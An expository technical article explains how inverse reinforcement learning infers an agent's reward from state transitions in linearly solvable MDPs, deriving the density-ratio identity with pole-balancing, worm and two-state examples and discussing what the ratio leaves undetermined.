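# Inferring an agent's objectives from state transitions: density-ratio estimation and direct likelihood

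## Learning what an agent wants from what it does

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's objective from a record of its behaviour. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program. Its objective is represented as a reward function, which gives every situation a number for how good it is for the agent. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the opposite direction, with a designer specifying the reward function and an algorithm finding, by trial and error, behaviour that earns a high total reward.

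Roboticists took up the problem because many tasks are easier to demonstrate than to specify. In *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) distinguish methods that copy a demonstrator's behaviour from methods that learn the objective behind it. A learned objective can still apply in situations the demonstrator never encountered. They cite a four-legged robot whose designers recovered a reward for foot placement from expert demonstrations and could then use it to plan steps on different terrain. Researchers who study movement use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to find out which costs the brain minimizes when it moves an arm or a leg. In AI safety, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues start *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* from the premise that a helpful and safe autonomous system must align its values with those of the people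 around it, which requires a way to learn those values.

Many inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods require a record of states and actions over whole episodes. One family of methods needs only pairs of successive states. These methods compare how the state changes when the agent pursues its goal with how it changes without control. They infer the reward from this comparison, either by maximising the likelihood of the observed behaviour or by estimating a ratio of probability densities.

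### A pole as a decision process

*Inverse reinforcement learning by density ratio estimation*, a patent by Eiji Uchibe and Kenji Doya, describes an experiment in which seven people each tried to swing up a pole and balance it by moving its base. The experiment used two poles, 73 cm and 29 cm long. A trial ended when the person had kept the pole upright for three seconds, or after 40 seconds.

The *state* of such a system is what one must know about it now to predict what it will do next. Here it consists of six numbers: the angle of the pole, the speed at which the angle changes, the horizontal and vertical position of the base, and the base's speed in each of those directions. The speeds matter because a pole at rest upright and a pole swinging through upright have the same angle but will move very differently. The *action* is the force that the person applies to the base. A *state transition*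 is a pair (x, y), where x is the state at one moment and y is the state at the next. If the probability distribution of y depends only on x and the current action, the system is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in this field. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state, which may also involve chance.

A simulated pole on a fixed pivot is a simpler example. Its state is two numbers, the angle and angular speed, and the action is a twisting force. In *確率推論による順・逆強化学習*, a set of slides on forward and inverse reinforcement learning, Uchibe uses the cosine of the pole's angle from upright as the reward. The reward is 1 when the pole is upright, 0 when it is horizontal and −1 when it hangs straight down.

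To choose what to do next, an agent must consider future rewards as well as the immediate one. A pole that hangs motionless and a pole that swings fast through the bottom both earn −1 at that moment, but the moving pole is much closer to being balanced. The *value function* V(x) is the total reward that an agent acting optimally can expect from state x onwards, minus its control costs, with later amounts given less weight. For each step into the future, that weight is multiplied by the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1. In the patent's simulation, a step lasted a hundredth of a second and γ was about 0.94, so a reward 40 steps away, or 0.4 seconds, counted for a tenth of an immediate one. With that γ, a pole that stays upright forever and earns 1 at every step has a value of 1/(1 − γ), or about 18, if holding it there has no control cost.

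### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the problem for MDPs and showed that it is ill-posed, meaning that the data do not single out one answer. For a finite set of states they characterised every reward function under which a given policy is optimal. Write R for the list of rewards, one per state, P\* for the table of transition probabilities under the agent's usual actions, P_a for the same table when the agent takes some other action a, and I for the identity matrix. The policy is optimal if, for every a,

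(P\* − P_a)(I − γP\*)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The product (I − γP\*)⁻¹R lists the values the agent obtains by following its policy. The inequality therefore requires that no single-step departure from the policy leads, on average, to states of higher value.

If the reward is the same number c everywhere, every state has the value c/(1 − γ), no departure makes any difference, and the left side is exactly zero, so the condition holds for every policy. An observer who watches someone balance a pole skilfully therefore cannot use this criterion to rule out that the person is indifferent to where the pole is. The criterion also cannot distinguish cos θ from 2 cos θ + 5, because both rank all policies in the same order.

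Ng and Russell found the same degeneracy whether the observer knows the entire policy or has only a finite set of recorded trajectories, so more data would not remove it. They proposed choosing, among the rewards that fit, one that makes the observed policy outperform the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. This turns the search into a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. But multiplying the reward by ever larger numbers increases the margin without limit, so, as lecture notes from Brown University (2024) explain, the analyst must also impose an upper bound on the reward, and may add a penalty that favours rewards with few non-zero entries. These are the analyst's preferences, and nothing in the agent's behaviour supports them. Some later researchers, including Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli in *Offline Inverse RL*, instead estimate the whole set of feasible rewards and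 postpone choosing one.

The discount factor γ raises a similar difficulty, since an observer does not see how far ahead the agent looks. Many existing algorithms assume that γ is known, according to *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

A stronger assumption about the agent can narrow the set of candidate objectives. If the penalty for control effort has a known form, the effort an agent spends reaching a state is evidence of how much it values that state. For example, effort spent keeping a pole upright is evidence that the agent values that position, because an agent indifferent to the pole's position would let it hang.

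### When the actions are out of sight

One can work out all six numbers of the pole task's state from successive frames of a film, but the film does not show the force the person's hand applies. Similarly, motion-capture recordings of walking contain the positions of the limbs but not the forces the muscles exert.

Inferring what animals want is harder still. Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, placed 80 to 150 *C. elegans* worms at a time on a plate that was warmer at one end and tracked them for an hour. They defined each worm's state as the temperature at its position and how fast that temperature was changing, because earlier work had shown that certain neurons of the worm respond to changes in temperature. They left out the worm's position on the plate, which the worm has no way of knowing. They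 then inferred what the worms wanted from the time series of these states.

An observer who sees both states and actions can tabulate what the agent does in each state and copy it. Without the actions, the observer sees only how likely each next state is, and that probability is an average over all the actions the agent might have taken, weighted by how often it takes each one. If the pole rises a little, the cause may have been a firm push, or a weak push and a favourable disturbance. Two agents that choose actions differently but produce the same distribution of next states therefore look identical.

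The *controlled density* π(y|x) gives the probability density of the next state y, given the current state x, when the agent pursues its objective. By itself it does not separate what the agent brought about from what would have happened anyway, such as a pole falling under gravity. The observer therefore also needs the *uncontrolled density* p(y|x), which describes the next state when the agent exerts no purposeful control. Yamaguchi and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a worm that crawls straight ahead while food lies to its right. Inertia carries the worm forward, and the extent to which it turns away from that path is the sign of a purpose. They modelled the uncontrolled motion as continuing in the same direction with some random disturbance.

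Other experimenters have chosen p differently. For the human pole task, Uchibe and Doya generated the uncontrolled transitions with a random policy and used the same set for all their subjects. In a study of a rat that learned to press the correct lever in response to a tone, Uchibe compared the animal's behaviour before and after learning. Physics without an agent, random action and untrained behaviour are quite different baselines, and the inferred reward is always relative to the one the analyst picked.

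### Density, likelihood and KL divergence

The angle of a pole can take any value in a range, and the probability that it takes one exact value is zero. A *probability density* therefore gives probability per unit, here per degree. Suppose the next angle is equally likely to fall anywhere between 10.0 and 10.5 degrees. The density there is 2 per degree, and the probability that the angle falls in any given 0.1-degree interval within that range is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. A density can exceed 1, as it does here, as long as the total probability is 1.

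Dividing one density by another cancels the units. If the controlled density at a next state is 6 per degree and the uncontrolled density is 2 per degree, control makes that transition three times as likely. The natural logarithm of this ratio, ln 3 or about 1.10, is the *log ratio* of the transition. It is positive when control makes the transition more likely, negative when control makes it less likely, and zero when control makes no difference.

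*Likelihood* is the probability, or density, that a model assigns to observed data, treated as a function of the model's unknown quantities. Suppose the pole starts with a slight lean to the right in ten transitions, then moves towards upright in eight and falls further in two. Let s be the unknown chance that this person brings the pole towards upright. The likelihood of the ten outcomes, in the order they occurred, is s⁸(1 − s)². This is about 0.0010 for s = 0.5, 0.0043 for s = 0.9, and 0.0067 for s = 0.8, where it peaks. *Maximum likelihood* is the rule of choosing the value of the unknown that makes the data most probable, here 0.8. In practice, people maximise the logarithm of the likelihood, which peaks in the same place and turns a product over thousands of transitions into a sum. In IRL, the unknown is an entire reward or value function.

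The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far one distribution is from another. It is the average, under the first distribution, of the log ratio of the first to the second. Suppose random jiggling of the base would bring the leaning pole towards upright with probability 0.5, while the person does so with probability 0.8. The log ratios are ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 for the good outcome and ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 for the bad one. Weighted by the person's probabilities, they average 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92, or about 0.19. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It also depends on their order. Inverting the ratios and averaging their logs under random jiggling gives about 0.22.

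The KL divergence can serve as a penalty for control. In a *linearly solvable Markov decision process* (LMDP), the agent directly chooses the distribution of the next state, π, instead of choosing an action. It receives the state reward r(x) minus the KL divergence between π and the uncontrolled distribution p. The penalty is zero if the agent leaves the uncontrolled distribution unchanged. The person in the example loses 0.19 units of reward at that step. The penalty would be infinite if π gave positive probability to a transition that is impossible without control, so *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2010) requires π to be zero wherever p is.

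### Two routes to the objective

The *likelihood route* estimates the value function from the observed transitions. In an LMDP, each candidate value function implies a controlled density, in which the agent has shifted probability towards next states of high value. An algorithm can therefore score each candidate by the probability it gives to the observed transitions, keep the best one, and calculate the reward from it. The shifted probabilities must still add up to 1, so the algorithm has to compute the *normalising integral*, ∫p(y|x)exp(γV(y))dy, at each observed starting state, and again whenever the candidate changes. With a small number of discrete states, the integral is an easy sum. With the six continuous numbers of the human pole task, a grid of only 20 cells per number has 64 million cells. The route also requires the observer to know p or to have estimated it.

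The *ratio route* needs two collections of transitions, one from the agent pursuing its goal and one from the uncontrolled system. It estimates how much more common each kind of transition is under control, for instance by training a classifier to tell the two collections apart. For an optimal agent in an LMDP, the log ratio equals r(x) + γV(y) − V(x), so fitting this expression to the estimated log ratios by regression yields both the reward and the value function, without computing the normalising integral separately. Uchibe (2017) notes in *Model-Free Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Logistic Regression* that a ratio of two densities is often easier to estimate than a density. However, the second collection must overlap enough with the first, because the ratio cannot be estimated where either collection has no transitions.

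Both approaches build on work in control theory. Kalman studied inverse optimality in 1964, in connection with the stability of control systems and without behavioural data. Kappen, in *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*, showed that the optimal control for a class of noisy problems can be found by averaging over randomly generated paths, a technique with roots in quantum mechanics. Todorov introduced the LMDP in 2007. Three years later, Dvijotham and Todorov used it to infer objectives with a maximum-likelihood algorithm, OptV, which they describe as the first inverse method that did not have to solve the agent's decision problem.

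Uchibe and Doya, at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, came to the inverse problem after using LMDPs to control a mobile robot. Their first ratio-based method, presented in *Inverse reinforcement learning using Dynamic Policy Programming* (2014), used the ratio between two policies and so still needed the agent's actions. The patent, first filed in August of that year, uses state transitions instead of policies. Uchibe later replaced the hand-picked functions for reward and value with neural networks. The likelihood method also stayed in use. In their work on worms, Yamaguchi and colleagues added a constraint to OptV that keeps the value function smooth, reasoning that animals act alike in similar states.

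## How the density ratio encodes the objective

The direct-likelihood and density-ratio methods both assume that the agent behaves optimally in an LMDP. This assumption gives an exact relation between what the agent wants and how much the agent changes the probability of each next state.

### The agent's problem

In an ordinary Markov decision process, an action such as "push left" affects the state only through the probabilities it gives to the possible next states. Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, therefore let the agent choose these probabilities directly. In state x it picks any density π(y|x) that is zero wherever p(y|x) is zero, earns

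r(x) − KL(π‖p) = r(x) − ∫π(y|x) ln[π(y|x)/p(y|x)] dy

and moves to a state drawn from π. Its aim is to make the expected discounted total of these earnings as large as possible. The condition on zeros also prevents the agent from jumping straight to its goal.

Todorov illustrates the trade-off with a coin. The agent loses 1 if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. It may bias the coin, but this adds the KL divergence from a fair coin to its loss. Leaving the coin fair gives an expected loss of 0.5, and making it always land tails gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. The best choice is a 0.27 probability of heads, for a combined loss of 0.38. An optimal agent in an LMDP therefore still lets bad outcomes happen sometimes, because ruling them out would increase the KL divergence by more than it would reduce the expected loss from those outcomes.

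### Deriving the ratio identity

The value of a state is the reward there plus the best available balance between future value and control cost:

V(x) = r(x) + max over π of ∫π(y|x) {γV(y) − ln[π(y|x)/p(y|x)]} dy.

This is the Bellman equation of the LMDP. To find the maximum, Todorov (2014), in *Linearly-Solvable Stochastic Optimal Control Problems*, rewrites the integral as a KL divergence. With discounting, the steps are as follows. Write N(x) for the normalising integral, ∫p(y|x)exp(γV(y))dy, and define a candidate density

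π\*(y|x) = p(y|x)exp(γV(y))/N(x).

It integrates to 1 because its numerator integrates to N(x). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

γV(y) = ln[π\*(y|x)/p(y|x)] + ln N(x).

Substituting this for γV(y) inside the braces cancels p, and the braces become

ln N(x) − ln[π(y|x)/π\*(y|x)].

The average of this under π is ln N(x) − KL(π‖π\*). The first term does not depend on what the agent chooses. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π = π\*. So π\* is the optimal density, and the Bellman equation reduces to

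V(x) = r(x) + ln N(x).

The definition of π\* also says that ln[π\*(y|x)/p(y|x)] = γV(y) − ln N(x). By the reduced Bellman equation, ln N(x) = V(x) − r(x). Replacing ln N(x) and dropping the asterisk gives the *ratio identity*:

ln[π(y|x)/p(y|x)] = r(x) + γV(y) − V(x).

Control multiplies the probability of each next state y by exp(γV(y)), which favours states with higher value, and by exp(r(x) − V(x)), which is the same for all next states and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The normalising integral no longer appears explicitly because its logarithm equals V(x) − r(x).

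The name "linearly solvable" comes from problems without discounting. If z(x) = exp(V(x)), the reduced Bellman equation is z(x) = exp(r(x))∫p(y|x)z(y)^γ dy, which is linear in z only when γ = 1. *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) excludes discounted problems for this reason. The ratio identity does not need linearity, and Uchibe notes that similar identities hold for other ways of totalling reward. If the agent adds up undiscounted rewards until it reaches a terminal state, γ is 1. If it maximises its average reward per step, γ is again 1 and that average is subtracted from r(x). Uchibe also lets the KL cost carry a weight 1/β, in which case the log ratio gives βr and βV, so an observer learns the reward only relative to that weight.

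### A world with two states

Suppose there are two states, A and B. Without control, the agent moves to each state with probability 1/2, regardless of its current state. The rewards are r(A) = 0 and r(B) = −1, and γ = 0.9.

Because p is the same from both states, so is N, and the reduced Bellman equation gives V(A) − V(B) = r(A) − r(B) = 1. Since r(A) = 0, it also gives V(A) = ln N. Here

N = ½[exp(0.9V(A)) + exp(0.9V(A) − 0.9)] = exp(0.9V(A)) × ½(1 + e^−0.9).

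Taking logarithms leaves 0.1V(A) = ln 0.703 = −0.352, so V(A) ≈ −3.52 and V(B) ≈ −4.52. The optimal probability of moving to A is 1/(1 + e^−0.9) ≈ 0.711 from either state, and the probability of moving to B is about 0.289. The identity holds for all four transitions:

| Transition | r(x) | γV(y) | −V(x) | Sum | ln(π/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | −3.168 | 3.520 | 0.352 | ln(0.711/0.5) = 0.352 |
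| A to B | 0 | −4.068 | 3.520 | −0.548 | ln(0.289/0.5) = −0.548 |
| B to A | −1 | −3.168 | 4.520 | 0.352 | ln(0.711/0.5) = 0.352 |
| B to B | −1 | −4.068 | 4.520 | −0.548 | ln(0.289/0.5) = −0.548 |

An agent that started in A and never exerted control would have a value of −4.5. One that forced every move to A would incur a penalty of ln 2 at each step, for a value of about −6.9. The optimal agent has a higher value than either.

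### Why the right side is not a temporal-difference error

The expression r(x) + γV(y) − V(x) looks like a *temporal-difference error*, which is the reward an agent has just received, plus the discounted value of the state it reached, minus the value of the state it left. Learning algorithms use this error to correct V, and it averages zero once V is right for the agent's policy.

Uchibe points out that r(x) in the identity is only the state-dependent part of the reward. The full reward also subtracts a control cost, so r(x) + γV(y) − V(x) averages to that cost instead of zero. In the two-state world the average is 0.711 × 0.352 − 0.289 × 0.548, or about 0.092, which is the KL divergence at every step. Subtracting it gives the true temporal-difference errors, 0.260 for moves to A and −0.640 for moves to B, which average to zero. Driving the original expression to zero on every transition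 would imply π = p, meaning the agent exerts no control.

In a later patent application, *Direct Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Density Ratio Estimation*, Uchibe and Doya (2017) make the same distinction but also write that the identity makes the temporal-difference error zero for the optimal value function. Both statements can hold if the error is calculated by subtracting each transition's own log ratio from r(x), instead of the average log ratio. The reward for moving from x to y is then r(x) − ln[π(y|x)/p(y|x)], and the error is zero on every transition.

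### Continuous motion

Someone who balances a pole applies a force and does not choose a probability density. LMDPs can nevertheless approximate such motion over short time steps. Consider a state that moves according to

dx = a(x)dt + B(x)(u dt + σ dω).

Here a(x) is the motion without control, including gravity, and u is the control force. The random disturbance ω is Brownian motion with strength σ. The matrix B(x) determines which parts of the state a force can change. It also multiplies the disturbance, so noise and control act in the same space. The agent's reward per unit of time is r(x) − |u|²/(2σ²).

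Over a short step h, the uncontrolled next state is approximately normal with mean x + ha(x) and covariance hσ²BBᵀ. The force shifts the mean by hBu and does not change the covariance. In one dimension, the KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same standard deviation s and means that differ by d is d²/(2s²). Setting d = hBu and s² = hσ²B² gives hu²/(2σ²), which is the quadratic control cost over the step.

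Uchibe and Doya simulated a pole 1 metre long with a mass of 1 kilogram, using h = 0.01 seconds and σ = 4. With these values, noise changes the angular speed by about 0.4 radians per second in each step. A torque of 10 newton-metres, roughly what it takes to hold the pole horizontal, changes it by 0.1 radians per second, a quarter as much. The KL cost is 0.1²/(2 × 0.4²), or about 0.03. A single transition is therefore weak evidence of whether a torque is being applied, and an observer needs many transitions.

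The two models still differ in that a force can only shift the distribution of the next state, whereas the agent in an LMDP can also narrow it or change its shape. As the time step h shrinks, the uncontrolled density covers a smaller region, where a smooth value function is almost linear. Multiplying a normal density by the exponential of a linear function shifts it without changing its shape. Dvijotham and Todorov state that, in the limit of short steps, the freedom to change the distribution's shape does not alter the optimal control. The optimal force is then σ²Bᵀ times the gradient of V, so the agent pushes toward higher value. The ratio identity is an approximation for steps of ordinary length.

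### When the premises fail

The derivation assumes that the agent can choose any density that p allows. Suppose instead that the agent in the two-state world can raise the probability of A to at most 0.6. It will choose 0.6, the closest it can get to 0.711. The log ratios are then ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.182 and ln(0.4/0.5) = −0.223. An observer who applies the identity sets their difference, 0.405, equal to 0.9[V(A) − V(B)]. The observer then mistakes the agent's limited control for a weaker preference, concluding that A is better than B by 0.45 when the true difference is 1.

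The control cost must also be a KL divergence. Todorov considers this a sensible and not particularly restrictive measure of control effort, since it becomes the familiar quadratic cost in continuous problems. However, it makes the control cost of a force depend on the amount of noise. If σ fell from 4 to 2 in the simulated pole, the same torque would have four times the control cost, although the motor would use no more energy. Todorov suggests compensating by rescaling the state reward. That can correct a mismatch that is the same in every direction, but not one in a robot whose noisiest joint also takes the most effort to move, because the model requires noisier directions to have lower control costs. The premise fails for an agent with no control cost. If such an agent can choose freely in the two-state world, it always moves to A, so the log ratio for B is minus infinity and no finite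 reward fits.

The KL cost also affects what the value function means. Todorov considers an agent that walks through a network towards a goal and loses 1 at every step. At one node all the routes are equally good, so the agent can follow the random walk with no KL cost. At another node only one direction is right, and steering that way adds a KL cost of 0.6. The second node has a lower value even though it is the same number of steps from the goal. An agent in an LMDP prefers places where errors do less harm, even when the reward function treats those places the same. An observer would be wrong to attribute such a preference to the agent's tastes if the agent did not incur this KL cost.

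The third premise is that the agent behaves optimally. A beginner who reaches A with probability 0.6 because of poor technique produces the same data as the expert with the weak lever, and the same data as an optimal agent for whom B is worse than A by only 0.45. Uchibe and Doya excluded two of the seven people in their pole-balancing experiment because those two had failed the task and the method needs successful behaviour.

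The remaining premise, which Dvijotham and Todorov call the key restriction, is that control can produce every transition that can happen by chance, and no others. Suppose the state includes the weather, and the agent prefers dry days but has no influence over the rain. The probability of rain is then the same under π and p, so the log ratio does not depend on whether it rains. The identity then implies that rainy and dry states have equal value, and the observer wrongly concludes that the agent does not care about the weather. Todorov considers this restriction a more serious limitation than the form of the cost, because it excludes systems with disturbances that the controls cannot counteract. The opposite error occurs if the agent never makes a transition that is possible by chance. If all values were finite, such a transition would have some probability, so the identity would attribute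 to the agent an infinite aversion to it.

### Embedding ordinary decision problems

Dvijotham and Todorov address the objection that inverse methods based on LMDPs solve the wrong problem, because the agent actually faces an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP). They reply that the LMDP formulation is newer but no less natural, because researchers often use decision processes to model physical systems, where actions are continuous and the state changes even without control. They also note that ordinary MDPs can be converted into LMDPs that usually have similar solutions.

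The conversion, or embedding, works on one state at a time. Let P(y|x,a) be the known probability that action a leads from x to y, and let R(x,a) be the reward for taking a in x. The analyst looks for a state reward r(x) and an uncontrolled distribution p such that imitating any original action earns what that action earned:

r(x) − KL(P(·|x,a)‖p(·|x)) = R(x,a) for every a.

These equations are linear in r(x) and the logarithms of p. With the condition that p sums to 1, they have exactly one solution if there are as many actions as possible next states and the actions' probability tables are linearly independent. In the inverse problem R is unknown, so Dvijotham and Todorov assume that R is the sum of an unknown state reward and a known action cost. The equations then give p and the difference between the original state reward and r(x). The analyst infers r(x) from behaviour and uses that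 difference to recover the original state reward.

In one of Todorov's tests, a machine has 100 levels of wear, and its owner decides at each of 50 steps how much to spend on repairs. The policy from the embedded problem cost 0.9% more than the optimal policy, while a random policy cost 64% more. Todorov had no theoretical bound on the error. Dvijotham and Todorov also give no guarantee for the inverse problem, but their method recovered a value function close to the true one in a grid world.

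A variation on the two-state world shows how the inference can go wrong. The agent has two free actions, one leading to A with probability 0.9 and the other leading to B with probability 0.9. By symmetry, the embedding gives p = 1/2 for each next state and raises the state reward by 0.368, the KL divergence of either action's next-state distribution from p. An ordinary agent that prefers A always takes the first action. An observer who applies the ratio identity sets ln(0.9/0.1) equal to 0.9[V(A) − V(B)] and infers that A is better than B by 2.44. The agent would behave the same way if the true difference were 0.1 or 10, so the inferred strength of preference comes from the embedding, not the data.

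Dvijotham and Todorov describe another connection between LMDPs and ordinary problems, for cases where each action has only one possible outcome. Multiplying all the rewards by an ever larger number makes the control cost negligible by comparison, so the LMDP's solution approaches that of the ordinary problem. Todorov used this to calculate shortest paths in a network of 190,914 internet routers. The limit is less useful for inference because the agent never takes an inferior step, and the log ratios for such steps go to minus infinity.

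### Testing additivity

The right side of the ratio identity is the sum of a function of the start state, r(x) − V(x), and a function of the end state, γV(y). This has a consequence that an observer can test without knowing r, V or γ. Write L(x, y) for the log ratio, and take two start states, x₁ and x₂, and two end states, y₁ and y₂, that are reachable from both. Then

L(x₁, y₁) − L(x₁, y₂) − L(x₂, y₁) + L(x₂, y₂) = 0.

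The functions of x cancel within each pair that shares a start state, and the functions of y cancel between the pairs. So control must change the odds of y₁ against y₂ by the same factor wherever the agent starts. In the two-state world, that factor is e^0.9, or about 2.46, whether the agent starts in A or B.

If an agent stays in its current state with probability 0.8 and p is still 1/2, the log ratio is 0.470 for staying and −0.916 for moving, so the double difference is 2 × (0.470 + 0.916) = 2.77. No state reward can produce this behaviour in an LMDP with that p. A reward that depended on the whole transition, such as a penalty for changing state, could explain it.

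With n states that are all reachable from one another, there are (n − 1)² independent double differences, or 81 for ten states, so the test can be demanding. The test is harder to apply to smooth motion, where two start states must be close together to share end states. In the simulated pole, noise and control act only on the angular speed, so the angle after a short step is the old angle plus h times the old speed. Two start states can lead to the same end state only if this sum is the same for both.

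An agent can pass the test even if the other premises are false. If L(x, y) = f(x) + g(y), setting V = g/γ and r = f + V gives a reward for which the observed π is exactly optimal. The agent with the weak lever passes because its log ratios are the same from both states, and so does the beginner. The test can therefore show that no state reward fits the data, but not that the agent holds the reward that does fit. The test also requires estimating L without assuming the identity. Uchibe and Doya's 2017 application describes one version that estimates the log ratio freely and then fits r and V to it, which leaves residuals to inspect. Another version builds the identity into the estimator, which forces every double difference to be zero.

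### Ratios of policies instead of transitions

In the version that Uchibe and Doya published in 2014, the agent chooses among real actions and pays for departing from a baseline policy. Let π(u|x) be the probability density of action u under the agent's policy, b(u|x) its density under the baseline, and P(y|x,u) the density of the next state after that action. The agent earns r(x) − KL(π(·|x)‖b(·|x)), where the divergence now compares the two policies. The derivation is the same as before, with the expected value of the next state in place of its actual value, and it gives

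ln[π(u|x)/b(u|x)] = r(x) + γ∫P(y|x,u)V(y)dy − V(x).

This version works even if the agent cannot freely control the distribution of the next state, or if noise and control act in different spaces. Rain that the agent cannot prevent enters the expected value. However, the observer must see the actions and know or estimate where they lead. The additivity test also no longer works in general, because the integral depends on x and u together. *Forward and inverse reinforcement learning sharing network weights and hyperparameters* (Uchibe and Doya, 2021) extends the model with a bonus for the randomness of the policy and lets the reward depend on the action.

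Uchibe's slides present the policy identity for observed actions and the transition identity for unobserved ones, and place the control cost on policies in both cases. The two identities are equivalent if each action always leads to its own next state. If outcomes are random, the transition identity no longer follows from a cost on policies. Suppose that in the two-state world one action leads to A with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, and that the baseline chooses between them at random. The first action's expected next value is higher by 0.2, so the agent takes it with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.18), or about 0.545. An observer who sees the actions recovers the true reward difference of 1. But the agent moves to A with probability only 0.509, so an observer who sees only the states and applies the transition identity infers a difference of 0.04.

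## What the ratio leaves undetermined

Suppose an observer has unlimited data and knows the log ratio L(x, y) exactly for every transition that can occur. The two routes then supply the same information, because the likelihood route finds the true controlled density π, and dividing π by p gives the ratio. Neither route can therefore determine anything that the exact ratio leaves open.

### Rewards up to a constant

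Add a number C to the reward of every state. The agent collects an extra C now, γC one step later, γ²C after that, and so on. These amounts sum to C/(1 − γ), so every value rises by C/(1 − γ). The right side of the ratio identity changes by

C + γC/(1 − γ) − C/(1 − γ) = 0,

and the agent behaves exactly as before. In the two-state world with γ = 0.9, rewards of 5 and 4 in place of 0 and −1 raise both values by 50 and leave the probability of moving to A at 0.711.

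This constant explains an apparent contradiction in the literature. Dvijotham and Todorov write that in an LMDP the policy uniquely defines the reward and value functions, and that the framework removes the ill-posedness Ng and Russell had found. Uchibe and Doya use the same framework but write in *Inverse reinforcement learning by density ratio estimation* that the problem is still ill-posed because of the shift by C.

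To see how much is unique, suppose that two pairs, (r, V) and (r′, V′), fit the same log ratio with the same p and γ, and write d = V′ − V. Subtracting one identity from the other gives

r′(x) − r(x) = d(x) − γd(y)

for every possible transition from x to y. Only the last term depends on y, so d must have the same value at all the states the agent can reach from x in one step. If this forces d to equal a single number D everywhere, then r′ − r = (1 − γ)D, which is again a constant. Dvijotham and Todorov are therefore right about differences between states, but not about absolute levels. Their own likelihood function does not change when one adds the same number to every value.

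The log ratio still narrows down the reward much more than optimality alone does. Ng and Russell's criterion could not separate the rewards cos θ, 2 cos θ + 5 and zero everywhere. The log ratio rules out the zero reward and, once the observer has fixed the weight on the control cost, the factor of 2 as well, so only the added constant 5 remains undetermined. Uchibe and Doya suggest choosing C so that no state has a negative cost, which gives the best state a reward of zero.

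The constant matters more for an agent that sums undiscounted rewards until it reaches a terminal state. Here γ = 1, so (1 − γ)D = 0, and the behaviour determines the rewards of the non-terminal states exactly. An extra reward at every step would visibly delay such an agent in reaching a terminal state.

### States that no transition links

The uniqueness argument works only if d has to be the same everywhere. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe when this happens. They call two states linked if the agent can reach both in one step from some common state, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. They prove that an observer can infer a reward that depends only on the state, up to a constant, exactly when all the states are linked. Their proof requires either that actions have deterministic outcomes or that the agent has enough different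 actions to steer among all possible next states. An agent in an LMDP can steer this way by assumption, and the subtraction above leads to the same linking condition without any record of actions.

The simplest failure occurs in a world with two regions and no passage between them, because each region has its own undetermined constant. In Uchibe and Doya's experiment, for example, people balanced a long pole in some trials and a short one in others. If the state included the pole's length, the log ratio could show how a person ranked the positions of each pole, but not which pole the person preferred.

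The ratio can leave rewards undetermined even when the agent can travel between all the states. For example, a night watchman might change floors at every step and choose only which room to enter. With γ = 0.9, adding 0.9 to the reward of every ground-floor room and subtracting 1 from the reward of every upstairs room lowers the value of each upstairs room by 1. The values of the ground-floor rooms and the log ratio stay the same. The observer can therefore compare rooms on the same floor but cannot tell whether the watchman likes being upstairs.

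The simulated pole has the same problem in a less obvious form. Torque acts only on the angular speed, so all the states reachable in one step from a given state have the same angle, and no chain of links connects one angle to another. The log ratio therefore stays the same if any function D(θ) of the angle is added to V and D(θ) − γD(θ + hv) is added to the reward, where v is the angular speed and θ + hv is the angle after one step of length h. An observer who allows the reward to depend on speed cannot rule out this change, but one who knows that the reward depends only on the angle, as cos θ does, can, because the added term is independent of v only if D is constant.

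In a physical pole, the random disturbance also moves the angle slightly within a step, by about 0.002 radians at the simulation's noise level. These small movements link different angles, but the links provide little evidence. A program that represents V as a weighted sum of smooth functions still returns a single answer, because a penalty on large weights selects one candidate for V. The inferred preference between distant angles may therefore depend more on the penalty than on the behaviour.

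### The discount factor

So far the observer has known γ. If r and V may be any functions, the log ratio does not determine it. For any other discount factor γ′ between 0 and 1, set

V′ = γV/γ′ and r′ = r − V + V′.

Then γ′V′(y) equals γV(y), and r′(x) − V′(x) equals r(x) − V(x), so the new functions give the same log ratio on every transition. They also satisfy the Bellman equation, so an agent with reward r′ and discount factor γ′ would behave this way.

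In the two-state world, the true values of A and B differ by 1 and γ is 0.9. An observer who assumes γ′ = 0.5 infers a value difference of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and a reward difference of 1 − 1 + 1.8 = 1.8. The inferred value difference is larger than the true one because an agent that cares less about the future must like A more to put the same effort into reaching it.

One can also write the inferred reward as r′ = r + (γ/γ′ − 1)V, so a wrong discount factor adds a multiple of the value function V to the reward. In the pole simulation, where γ is about 0.94, an observer who assumes 0.5 adds about 0.89V. Swinging fast through the bottom has a higher value than hanging still, so this observer concludes that fast swinging is itself rewarded. An observer who assumes 0.99 subtracts about 0.05V and concludes that it is slightly penalized.

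For a far-sighted agent, even a small error in the assumed discount factor γ can matter, because values may be much larger than rewards. Suppose a good and a bad state differ in reward by 1, and an agent with γ = 0.99 almost never moves between them. Their values differ by nearly 100. An observer who assumes γ = 0.95 infers a reward difference of about 5.2.

Restrictions on the reward can help determine the discount factor. If the observer knows that the reward depends only on the pole's angle, most values of γ′ are impossible, because r′ would also depend on speed. Uchibe and Doya choose γ by cross-validation, but they build r and V from the same set of functions, which can also represent r′ for every γ′. Only the penalties on the weights can then give a reason to prefer one discount factor over another.

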